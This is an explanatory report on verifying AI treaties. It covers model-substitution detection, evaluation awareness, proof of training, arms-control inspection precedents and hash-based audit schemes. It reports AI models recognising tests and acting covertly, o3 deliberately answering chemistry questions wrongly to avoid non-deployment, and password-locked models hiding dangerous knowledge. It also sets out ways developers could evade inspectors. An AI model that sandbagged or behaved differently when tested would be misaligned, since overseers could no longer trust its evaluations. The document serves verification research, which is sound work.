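Inspectors who rely on performance scores could easily miss a substitute model. One shadow endpoint that advertised GPT-4o-mini appeared to be running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The two models score almost the same on a set of difficult science questions, with 44.61 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and 42.93 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, but they differ more on competition mathematics, with 14.44 and 3.33 per cent. A developer that knew which test inspectors would use could choose a substitute that scores similarly on it.

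The reverse also happened with Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three shadow services passed the fingerprint test, but their accuracy on medical questions was about 37 per cent, compared with 83.82 per cent for Google's own service. They also looked safer in one attack designed to draw out harmful answers, scoring about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for Google's service. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause. An evaluator who had tested only a shadow service would have underestimated the real model's risk, even though the fingerprint matched.

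A provider can make detection harder by replacing only some of the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a way to detect this. The auditor runs the advertised model on its own computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make the whole batch more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for that shift. It then counts the answers that are still very surprising and raises an alarm if there are too many.

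The company tested the method on 26 honest endpoints and on mixtures in which a substitute wrote some of the answers. No honest endpoint had a false-alarm rate above 6.9 per cent. When a substitute wrote 10 per cent of the answers, 200 requests gave at least a 69 per cent chance of detection in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and setting. In a setting with short answers, Model Equality Testing and another older test detected none of the 10 per cent substitutions after the company had adjusted them to tolerate the same honest variation. But *API-TAIL* also missed some substitutions. With ordinary user settings, it never detected one model's previous version writing 10 per cent of the answers when they came from the developer's own platform, even with 400 requests. It detected that version fairly well when another provider supplied the answers.

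Tests based on the text a model writes can flag an honest provider as dishonest. *AgentProv* (2026) instead tests what the model does. It presents situations in which the model has to choose among software tools, and compares the pattern of choices with that of a trusted reference. The method correctly told the models apart in all 630 pairs of different model versions.

False accusations would matter much more between governments than between a customer and a shop. An inspectorate that ran a weekly test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would expect two or three false alarms a year from an honest developer. It could require stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but it would then miss more substitutions.

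The tests also need a trusted reference. Gao's team had Meta's published weights, and TokenRhythm audited models that could be downloaded. If a state refuses to let its rival hold the weights of its best model, inspectors have no such reference unless both sides can agree on a protected computer to hold a copy. Without a reference, an inspector can establish that a service has changed since last month, but not that it was running the model it claimed to run last month.

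All of these methods also depend on the service treating inspectors' questions like everyone else's. If a service sends a random 10 per cent of requests to model B, an inspector who makes 200 requests has a less than one in a billion chance of never reaching B. But if it sends only the defence ministry's requests to B, the inspector will never reach B, however many requests they make. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses attacks that include such special treatment of test questions. Baker and colleagues say a dishonest developer might recognise inspectors by their questions or internet addresses, although they think this may be difficult. They also point out that tests of public services would miss models that a developer uses only internally.

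### When the model recognises the test

Inspectors can test the right weights and still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves better, or performs worse, when it detects that it is being tested.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model several questions about whether a record came from a test. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random record of real use, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and within each commercial family the newest model scored highest.

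Li and colleagues regard these scores as an upper bound on how well a model would recognise tests without prompting, provided it answers honestly. The records of real use came from public collections, which may differ from developers' own traffic. The style of the model that wrote a record also affected the results. All the judges rated records from Claude models as more like real use than records from GPT or Gemini models.

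Recognising a test is a problem only if the model changes its behaviour as a result, and some models do. In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or withholding relevant information. Across 26 kinds of test, the rate of covert action fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But the models often mentioned in their written reasoning that someone might be testing them. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers altered this reasoning to make the models more aware of a test, and more common when they altered it to make them less aware. The researchers therefore could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

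The same work included an example of deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging. In one test, o3 found a document saying that a model would not be deployed if it did too well on chemistry questions. Its reasoning shows that it then chose to answer some questions wrongly. An inspector checking a limit on dangerous abilities would have seen only a low score. The researchers had planted the document, so the example shows that a model can sandbag, but not how often this happens in ordinary tests.

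Developers' reports on new models, called system cards, suggest that the problem is growing. Li and colleagues note that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of the runs in which Apollo looked for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, where the share of explicit mentions rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In a case that Anthropic reported in 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give a formal assessment of a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) highlights this case, in which the evaluator couldn't reach a conclusion even with access to the right model.

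A model that says nothing about a test may also have recognised it. Heidari and colleagues studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters and found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separated test questions from real conversations. The pattern scored above 0.7 in all six, on the same scale from guessing to perfect recognition. But at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign that it knew about the test, and the pattern did not reliably predict what a model wrote on individual questions. The pattern may partly reflect how benchmark questions differ in style from ordinary chat, so it doesn't prove that the models understood their situation. Still, inspectors who read only a model's reasoning would probably miss some cases where it had recognised a test.

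An inspector with access to a model's internals could find out whether its good conduct depends on recognising the test. Li and colleagues cite several teams, including Anthropic's, that altered the internal activity associated with recognising a test and found that the model's safety-related behaviour changed. But this method requires the deep access that a developer is most reluctant to grant to a rival.

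### Who is deceiving the inspectors

Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software that recognised the emissions test, but an AI model can come to recognise tests without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues followed two open models through successive stages of training and found that an internal pattern separating tests from real use was already present after the initial training on large amounts of text. The pattern became clearer when the developers fine-tuned the models on examples of good answers, and then stayed about the same. Nothing suggests that the developers wanted the models to recognise tests.

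A developer can also produce the effect on purpose. Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed in a 2025 paper that researchers can train a model to hide its knowledge of dangerous subjects from anyone without a password, while still doing well on general questions. An inspector without the password would see a model that seemed capable and harmless. Its weights would be identical to those in use, so comparing the files would not expose the hidden knowledge.

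If a model passes inspectors' tests but behaves differently in service, its developer may have trained it to do so, or may be as mistaken about it as the inspectors. The difference matters for a treaty because only the first developer has cheated. Training data and internal messages could help to distinguish the two cases. For a deliberate scheme, somebody would have had to prepare training examples that reward different behaviour in tests and in service. Evidence that a developer had noticed unplanned behaviour and kept quiet would place the case between the two.

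Treating every such discrepancy as a violation would discourage honest developers from looking for them, but treating none as a violation would give dishonest developers an easy excuse. A treaty could require developers to report the behaviour when they find it and to keep the model out of service until inspectors have examined it. Blame would then matter less, although inspectors would still need a reliable way to find the behaviour when nobody reports it.

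### Proving how a model was trained

Inspectors also have to connect a model with the computation that produced it. In 2021 researchers proposed proof of learning, a scheme meant to let developers show that they had trained a model themselves rather than stolen it. The developer keeps regular checkpoints, along with the training data and the order in which it was used. A verifier picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training and compares the resulting weights with the recorded ones. Because chips introduce small random differences, the two rarely match exactly, so the verifier has to accept a result that is close enough.

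This tolerance makes forgery possible. In 2022 two research teams published ways to produce records that passed the check without the honest training the records were supposed to document. *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2024) sorts such forgeries by what the forger invents first. In one kind, the forger invents data or methods and runs them to produce a sequence of checkpoints. In another, the forger invents the sequence of checkpoints and then looks for data and methods that seem to explain it, so the method in the record is not the one that produced the checkpoints.

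*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) combined several checks to repair the scheme. Repeating the training takes so much compute that a verifier can do it for only a small share of the record, but other checks need less compute and can cover all of it. The verifier looks for sudden jumps in the model's error and for unusually large changes in the weights between checkpoints. It can also test whether a checkpoint does slightly better on the data it has supposedly just seen than on similar data it has not seen yet, as models tend to do. If the checkpoint does not, the record is suspect. According to the paper, its methods together address all the attacks then known against proof of learning, but an attacker who has read the paper can look for new ones.

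A treaty needs a somewhat different proof, because a thief wants to invent a history for a model that someone else trained, while a state that breaks a compute cap knows the model's true history and wants to report a false one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) therefore proposes a "proof of training transcript", which requires the verifier to establish that the developer has reported the original training record, or one very close to it. Chips would save occasional samples of the weights they were working on, and the reported training would have to produce weights that match those samples.

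The rules could also require the developer to commit to parts of the record, such as its data and settings, when training begins. That would make it harder to forge a record by working backwards, because the forger would have to fix those parts before knowing the result. A developer might also split one long run into several. With a cap of 10^26 operations, a run of 2.4 × 10^26 could appear in the records as three permitted runs of 8 × 10^25, with each later run starting from the weights that the previous one produced. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* would require every run to start from random numbers that a known formula generates from a short code, so that a developer could not pass off half-trained weights as a fresh start. Developers often have legitimate reasons to continue training an existing model, so a treaty would have to allow this and count the earlier computation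 toward the total.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed testing for code and data designed to fool verifiers who repeat only part of the training as an open research problem. Verifiers also need a place to repeat the training without exposing the developer's methods, which raises the separate problem of checking recorded computation without handing over the records.

Even an unforgeable proof covers only the run the developer submits. In the example with two models, the developer could prove every step of model A's training and still deploy model B. To detect B, inspectors would have to check the weights in use or find computing that the declared runs do not account for, possibly in a data centre they do not know exists.

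## How arms inspectors have been kept from secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a host hide equipment and papers from inspectors if it can show by other means that the hidden items have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Diplomats call this managed access. Other treaties and experiments have protected secrets by keeping inspectors outside the factory, or by using an instrument that measures a weapon but displays only a yes or no. A host that wants to cheat can exploit any of these methods.

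### Managed access at chemical plants

The fullest version applies to challenge inspections, and the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets out how it works. At a briefing before the inspectors go in, the host may point out what it considers sensitive and irrelevant to their concern. The inspectors then write a plan of what they want to see, and the two sides negotiate over each place. The host may:

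- remove sensitive papers from offices;
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers;
- log off computers and switch off instruments that display data;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether certain listed chemicals, or the products they break down into, are present;
- let inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

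The host then has to make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It may protect national security and respect constitutional limits on searches, but it may not use either as an excuse to hide a violation. If it refuses full access to something, it has to try to resolve the inspectors' concern another way.

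Suppose a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may choose any five to enter. If the host does forbidden work in one building, the inspectors have a 25 per cent chance of entering it. If the work occupies four buildings, they have a 72 per cent chance of entering at least one. The host keeps 15 buildings out of sight but cannot limit the inspectors to harmless ones.

To protect company secrets, inspectors from the OPCW, which enforces the Chemical Weapons Convention, can run their instruments in a "blinded" mode that reports only chemicals in an agreed database. This hides a drug company's secret ingredient, but it would also hide a weapon that nobody had listed. The nerve agent used in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 belonged to the Novichok family, which states added to the convention's lists only in 2019, so a test limited to the earlier lists could have missed it.

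The convention's confidentiality annex determines who keeps the data and who can see it. A state can make information confidential by designating it so. The OPCW stores confidential material on its own premises, but photographs and plans that inspectors need only for one plant can stay locked up at that plant. Staff see only what their work requires, and secrecy agreements bind them for five years after they leave. Inspection reports may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If an employee leaks a secret, the Director-General can discipline them and, in serious cases, waive their legal immunity. The OPCW is not liable, so a company whose process leaked could not recover its losses from it.

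The rules also bar nationals of the accusing state and the inspected state from a challenge inspection team, which makes the kind of spying that went on in Iraq harder but not impossible. Nobody knows how well all this would work against a determined cheat. According to BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that escorts OPCW inspectors, no challenge inspection has taken place anywhere.

### The biological weapons protocol

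From 1995 to 2001, states negotiated an inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. The draft borrowed managed access and gave hosts considerable control over routine visits. In July 2001 the United States rejected it, saying the protocol would not expose cheats and would endanger national security and confidential business information. Managed access could have addressed some of these objections much better than others.

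Drug companies feared for their trade secrets, with more reason than chemical companies had. An inspector can learn what was in a tank from a chemical sample, but one who takes away a sample of a living production strain can grow it, and so may have the means of making the product. Negotiators could address much of this risk by having inspectors analyse samples on site and then destroy them. The American chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which suggests that commercial secrecy alone need not have prevented an agreement.

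Managed access was harder to apply to biodefence. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercially available parts. The US government described both projects as defensive. Managed access protects secrets unrelated to the suspected violation, but an inspector would have needed to examine these secret projects themselves. The bomblet was itself the evidence, so letting inspectors see it would have shown foreigners which attacks the United States was studying.

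The dispute over export controls had little to do with inspections. Western governments coordinate restrictions on sensitive biological equipment through the Australia Group, an informal forum founded in 1985. Iran and several other developing countries argued that members of the convention in good standing should be able to buy such equipment freely, while the United States wanted to keep the restrictions. No inspection technique could have settled that argument, so the protocol's collapse is weak evidence about whether inspectors can protect secrets.

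### Measuring missiles at the factory gate

The American inspectors who lived beside the Votkinsk missile factory under the INF Treaty could patrol its fence and examine what came out, but they were not allowed inside. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, explains why it was difficult to tell from outside which missiles were leaving. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the permitted SS-25, an intercontinental missile. The two had similar first stages, travelled in canisters of similar size and weight, and left in similar railcars. But the SS-25's second stage was longer, at 3.07 metres compared with 2.87 metres for the SS-20.

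Inspectors could look inside any railcar at least 14 metres long and could also pull it through CargoScan, an X-ray machine that measured the missile's second stage inside its closed canister. According to FAS's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, each pixel of the image represented 7.2 millimetres, so the 20-centimetre difference between the stages covered about 28 pixels. That was more than enough to tell the stages apart, but the image was too coarse to show the missile's fine details.

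The inspectors could also have a canister opened eight times a year. If the factory shipped 80 missiles in a year and five were disguised SS-20s, eight random openings would have a 42 per cent chance of exposing at least one. CargoScan was meant to check the unopened canisters.

The Soviet inspectors in Magna, Utah, watched a plant that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. According to FAS, 400 to 500 vehicles came and went each week, but the inspectors needed to examine closely only those large enough to carry the missile's first stage. At first they used a tape measure and a fixed rod. The memorandum ruled out X-ray equipment at Magna for the time being. To install it later, the Soviet Union would have to explain which design features would stop the machine from imaging parts of a missile that the two sides had agreed to exclude. The machine's resolution could be no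 better than 10 millimetres.

Hosts could also reject any inspection equipment that could do something unrelated to the treaty. The radios that inspectors carried on perimeter patrols were limited to one agreed frequency, and the host could examine them at any time. FAS notes that nearly every right was reciprocal, so each side had to expect that its own plant would face whatever it demanded of the other's.

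These rules kept inspectors away from the production lines, but they could still learn how many SS-25s the factory made by watching every missile leave. The Soviet Union had to accept revealing this number for inspection at the gate to work.

CargoScan took much longer to agree on than the tape measure. In early 1990 Soviet officials raised concerns about how the Americans would store its magnetic tapes, who would operate it and whether it was safe. In FAS's account, the inspectors asked to scan a missile on 1 March, and the Soviet side refused. The Americans watched the missile's railcar until 9 March, when Soviet officials moved it out unscanned. Two more missiles left the same day. The inspectors had the first canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand, and the US Secretary of State protested. Experts from both countries then spent five days at the plant, and by the end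 of the month the machine was scanning missiles under revised procedures. The delay had already done political damage, as opponents of the treaty such as Senator Jesse Helms cited it as proof that peace could not be verified (The Moscow Times, 2015).

### Counting warheads by their neutrons

Inspectors at missile bases faced the same problem but had no X-ray machine. The Soviet Union was converting some SS-20 bases to house SS-25s, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so the two missiles gave off different patterns of fast neutrons. *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, from Sandia National Laboratories, notes that no other verification provision in the treaty dealt with the weapons' nuclear components.

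Inspectors needed benchmark readings from a genuine missile of each type. FAS's *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* reports that an American team took these in the summer of 1989 at one SS-20 base and one SS-25 base. Later teams took readings only from outside each canister and compared them with the benchmarks. The missile passed unless a reading differed by more than 50 per cent, in which case the host had to open the canister.

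With such a wide tolerance, a crude instrument was good enough. But the tolerance also left room for deception, because an SS-20 with two of its warheads removed might have given readings much like an SS-25's. The treaty reduced this risk by letting inspectors choose one canister at random and have it opened, whatever the readings were.

These checks covered only places named in the treaty. The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019, according to NTI's *INF Treaty*, after the United States withdrew. The United States had accused Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile. A Russian design bureau in Yekaterinburg had developed that missile, so even perfect monitoring at the Votkinsk gate would not have detected it.

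### Instruments that show only yes or no

Under a treaty on dismantling warheads, inspectors would need to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, avoided this problem because its inspectors verified missiles and other delivery vehicles and counted warheads only indirectly (Göttsche and Kirchner, 2017). A detailed measurement of a warhead would reveal its design, because the energies of its gamma rays indicate which isotopes it contains and its neutrons help to show how much nuclear material is there.

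An information barrier puts a device between the measurement and the inspector. In a joint working paper for the 2010 review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK and Norway describe a device that compares the data with criteria agreed in advance and reports only a pass or a fail.

The host must be sure that the device leaks no secrets, for example through a hidden transmitter or a memory chip that the inspector takes home. The inspector must be sure that the device is measuring the real object and that its green light is accurate. These demands conflict once the device has been near a warhead, because the host won't let it leave and the inspector can no longer take it apart.

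One solution is for the host to supply ten identical devices. Inspectors choose one at random for the measurement and take the other nine home to dismantle. If the host has rigged one of them, the inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of taking the rigged one home. They would still have to recognise the tampering, which is hard in a modern chip with billions of transistors. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser of Princeton University presented a barrier built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The 6502 is simple enough to examine under a microscope, and its makers had no reason to sabotage it because no treaty then required such inspections.

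Britain and Norway designed a barrier together. The UK government calls their project the first attempt by a state with nuclear weapons and one without them to collaborate in this field. In a 2009 exercise in Norway they swapped roles, with Norwegians playing the nuclear-armed hosts and Britons the inspectors. The mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The exercise could test procedures and whether two teams with opposing interests could agree on them, but it could not show how the barrier would perform on a real warhead or against a host trying to cheat.

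### How a barrier makes room for a decoy

An information barrier tests an object against a set definition of a warhead, and a host can build a decoy that meets the definition. Suppose a real warhead contains 4 kilograms of plutonium and the barrier shows a green light for anything with at least half a kilogram. The inspector learns very little about the design, but the host can present a can holding half a kilogram of plutonium and keep the warhead. If the threshold is 3.9 kilograms, a decoy needs almost as much plutonium as a warhead, but the inspector learns that this type of warhead contains at least that much.

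Negotiators can add criteria such as isotopic composition and mass to the presence of plutonium or uranium. Göttsche and Kirchner assess how well instruments can measure all three. Each added criterion makes a decoy more expensive but reveals more about the weapon to the inspector. Measurements are also less reliable when the inspector does not know what else is in the container, because surrounding material can absorb the radiation.

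Showing that a place contains no warheads is easier than showing that a warhead is real. UNIDIR's *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) tested procedures for an agreement that would remove nuclear weapons from storage sites near the missiles or aircraft that deliver them. Inspectors don't need to tell a real warhead from a fake, because anything that might be a warhead is a problem. The host's warhead designs stay secret because the warheads are somewhere else. But inspectors who confirm that one store is empty still need other evidence about where the weapons went.

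### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a test that compares a submitted warhead with a reference warhead, which avoids setting a threshold. The test is designed to reveal only whether the two match. The three borrowed the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why.

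A neutron beam passes through the warhead into a set of detectors. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the raw counts would form a picture of the design. To prevent this, the host secretly preloads each detector with a count before the test. If N is the count a detector would record with nothing in the beam, and n is the count it would record behind the reference warhead, the host preloads N − n. When a submitted object lets m neutrons through, the detector shows

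(N − n) + m.

If the object matches the reference, m equals n and every detector shows N, as though nothing had been in the beam. In this example N is 1,000, and the decoy lets through 900 neutrons at position B:

| Position | Count behind the reference | Preloaded count | Reading for a true match | Reading for the decoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
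| C | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Real counts fluctuate at random, and the size of the fluctuation could reveal the design. The host therefore gives the preloaded counts similar random variation, so that every reading for a true match varies around 1,000 by about 32. A reading of 1,200 is off by more than six times that amount. It also reveals something about how the two objects differ, so an honest host would have to be careful to place a genuine warhead at the right angle.

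A cheating host could preload the detectors to suit the decoy. The inspector guards against this by randomly choosing which of two preloaded sets goes behind the reference and which behind the submitted object. A set prepared for the decoy has an even chance of being placed behind the reference, where it gives the wrong reading. Over five rounds with fresh detectors, the host would have about a 3 per cent chance of escaping detection.

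In 2016 a team including Glaser and Goldston tested the principle on steel and aluminium cubes, not a warhead, and could tell different arrangements apart. Transmission depends mainly on density and shape, so inspectors would also need a way to check the isotopes.

The comparison is reliable only if the reference warhead is real. If the host supplies a fake reference and a hundred matching fakes, all hundred will pass, however accurate the measurements are. Inspectors could choose the reference themselves from missiles on active duty, because a state is unlikely to rely on fake warheads to deter its enemies. They would then have to seal the chosen warhead and watch it until the test. The American team that took the 1989 benchmarks faced a milder form of this problem and went to operating bases to measure missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying.

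### What carries over to AI

Managed access suits a cap on training compute fairly well, because inspectors could count chips and read power meters while the host covered screens and kept them away from the code. It works much less well when inspectors need to examine the secret itself, as in biodefence. An inspector checking for a forbidden training method has to see how the developer trains its models. Staff at a chemical plant can log off the computers and still show inspectors the tanks and pipes, but an AI developer that logged off its computers would hide nearly everything relevant.

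The chemical inspectors' exit rules also depend on evidence being bulky. Inspectors may search vehicles leaving the site but not people or their private cars. The host has up to 108 hours after the inspectors enter the country to give them access to the site. In that time an AI developer could delete records, send a model elsewhere over the network or let an engineer carry it out on a drive.

Gate monitoring could work for chips, which inspectors can count as they leave a factory or enter a data centre. It is harder to apply to models. The missile plant at Votkinsk had one railway line and one road, and an SS-20 was too big to carry out by hand, but a model can leave through any network cable. A developer can also load a different model onto the same chips in minutes without disturbing a seal on the racks, whereas the Soviet Union could not lengthen a missile stage by 20 centimetres on its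 way to the gate.

Software is in one respect easier to check than a warhead, because inspectors can compare two files exactly, without allowing for random variation in neutron counts. But changing even one weight out of a trillion makes the files differ without noticeably changing what the model does, so a mismatch may be innocent.

Inspectors could also partly solve the reference problem by taking their reference from a service with paying customers, at a time the developer can't predict. A developer would lose business if it served a deliberately weakened model all year. This would not help with a model used only by the developer's own staff or an army. Inspectors would also need trustworthy equipment to copy or compare the weights, and a processor as simple as those of the 1970s could not check a trillion of them.

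*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) is cautiously optimistic about rules on large-scale training with specialised chips. Baker argues that, with enough preparation, secrecy would be no worse a problem than those nuclear negotiators have already managed. Nearly all states disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities were, and the superpowers told each other where they kept nuclear weapons. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, but Baker counts at most a few known attempts at serious cheating, so the evidence is limited. An earlier IAEA system, designed mainly for declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

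His optimism depends on someone developing a secure, affordable way to inspect AI chips without exposing the owner's data, and it does not extend to determining what a finished model can do. His other recommendation, which needs no new technology, is that states begin with a limited system and expand it, as the superpowers did when they accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. Rivals could start with an agreement covering only chip inventories, for example, so that their first dispute like the one over CargoScan would involve something less valuable than their best models.

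## Checking recorded computation without handing over the records

Suppose a treaty lets a developer use only models that have passed a test. Inspectors who send their own questions to the developer's service can't tell whether the defence ministry gets its answers from the same model. They would learn more by taking a random sample of the service's actual answers, rerunning the tested model on the same requests and comparing the text. But doing this themselves would require the model's weights and the customers' messages, which no developer would hand to a rival.

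Several designs try to let an inspecting party check recorded computation without receiving the records. A monitor on the site's network link computes a short code from each batch of traffic and sends only the codes to the inspecting party, while the developer keeps the traffic. Weeks or months later, the inspecting party picks some codes at random. The developer then loads the matching records into a closed group of computers on its own site, which rerun the computation and release only an agreed answer, such as pass or fail.

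### Commit, challenge and recompute

The code is a hash, typically 32 bytes long however large the record is. The same record always produces the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different record with that hash. The developer commits itself to the record, without revealing it, by letting the hash leave the site. If inspectors ask in June for a record from March, the developer can't rewrite it, because the new version wouldn't match the hash the inspecting party has held since March.

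The random challenge stops the developer from choosing its best examples. The closed computers prevent leaks because inspectors receive an answer about the record but not the record itself. The order of the steps also matters, because a developer that knew in advance which hours inspectors would check could do its forbidden work during other hours.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, by Yonadav Shavit, describes an early version. Chips would occasionally save copies of the weights, at random moments so that a developer couldn't swap in other weights just beforehand. Inspectors would see only a hash of each copy. They would pick chips at random, and the developer would account for those chips' hashes by repeating short stretches of training in a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

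Shavit also estimated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 H100 chips, each of which saves a copy about every ten days, and the treaty's limit is 1.27 × 10^26 operations. Inspectors who examined about 60 chips a year would have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of twice the limit within 30 days of its end. If the limit were about 10^25 operations, they would have to examine 771 chips a year. Shavit calculated that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could enforce that lower limit on ten million somewhat faster chips worldwide. For comparison, the IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021.

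This version depends on logging software that a state might tamper with, so later designs move the recording off the chip. Baker and colleagues treat network monitors and partial reruns as separate layers of verification, each of which could in principle establish compliance without the other. Developers could add some versions of these layers to chips they already own.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a gateway that hashes the contents of all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. A passive splitter, which divides the light in an optical fibre, gives the developer a copy of everything the gateway sends to the inspecting party. The developer can then recompute the hashes and confirm that the gateway sends the inspecting party nothing else.

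Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* adds the challenge and the rerun. The paper is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The closed environment would contain at least three small clusters: one that the developer trusts, one that the inspecting party trusts and one that a third party trusts. All three would run the same check on the same records, and an answer would leave the environment only if their results matched. The developer would also list what each stretch of traffic contained, so that inspectors could direct their challenges at, say, answers to customers rather than file downloads.

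### What the hashes cost and reveal

The developer has to store its traffic for as long as inspectors may ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the cost for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens (word fragments) per second. If every token travels in its own message of 200 bytes, the site sends out

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 = 4 × 10^10 bytes per second,

or about 1,260 petabytes a year. Enough hard drives for this would cost around €22.5 million, which is less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. Compression and larger messages would reduce the amount considerably.

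Nobody can reverse a hash, but the inspecting party can guess the message behind it. If a message contains a single token from a vocabulary of 200,000 and is otherwise predictable, it can hash all 200,000 possible messages and look for a match. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip, computing 2 × 10^14 hashes per second, could recover almost any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens within a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message or computing one hash for every hundred packets of data. Even then, the number of hashes could reveal how busy the site is, the kind of side information that Daley worries about.

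### How many records to check

If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors check n of them at random, the chance that they find at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% falsification | Chance of catching a 0.1% falsification |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

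The total number of records hardly affects the chance of detecting false ones. Cankaya uses the example of 200,000 chips that answer about 17 billion requests a day. Inspectors who checked 3,000 of those requests, or one in 5.7 million, would have a 95 per cent chance of finding a false record if 0.1 per cent were false.

Sampling can detect large-scale cheating but would almost certainly miss a single false answer among the 17 billion. Suppose every record covers the same amount of chip time. A developer that gives its whole site to a forbidden training run for ten days has to falsify 2.7 per cent of the year's records, and inspectors need about 110 checks for a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If the run uses only 1 per cent of the chips for those ten days, they need about 11,000 checks. That number doubles to about 22,000 if a forged record passes the check half the time.

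These designs assume a "covert adversary", a party that would like to cheat but only if it can still appear compliant. Cankaya takes the idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell. Such a party will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty is greater than the expected gain. With 300 checks, for instance, a developer that falsifies 0.1 per cent of its records has a 26 per cent chance of being caught, so the penalty must be about four times the gain to deter it. No amount of sampling would deter a government that expects a mild penalty or has already decided to leave the treaty.

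A covert adversary can also build a replica of the monitoring system and practise on it in secret. But it has to commit to its records before it knows how inspectors will test them. Shavit suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Inspectors can also retest old records with better software, so a forged record may have to pass tests that didn't exist when it was made.

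### Why reruns differ

A rerun can give a different result even if nobody has cheated, because chips round as they go. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. AI chips add thousands of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the chip handles together.

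A tiny difference can make the model choose another word, which changes the rest of the answer. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model received the same request 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, even though it always had to choose the most likely next token.

Inspectors can deal with this by tolerating small differences. Models usually pick each token with some randomness, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. In the method that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the developer and the inspectors use the same seed. The rerun computes a score for every possible token i,

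z_i = ℓ_i + T × g_i,

where ℓ_i is the model's own score for the token, g_i is a random number derived from the seed, and T is the temperature, which controls how much randomness counts. The token with the highest z wins. If the developer reports a different token, inspectors measure how far its score falls short of the winner's. A shortfall of 0.01 could easily be a rounding error, while a shortfall of 3 probably means that the developer did something else.

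In these experiments, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. The method could also distinguish a model from a version with its weights compressed to four bits each. Given 300 tokens, it scored above 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it, because the rerun can process the whole text at once, which is often three to five times as fast.

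Karvonen and colleagues set the threshold for an alarm by measuring how much honest systems differ from one another. Allowing more kinds of equipment makes small violations harder to detect. With one 30-billion-parameter model, for example, differences between two types of Nvidia chip partly hid a change in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

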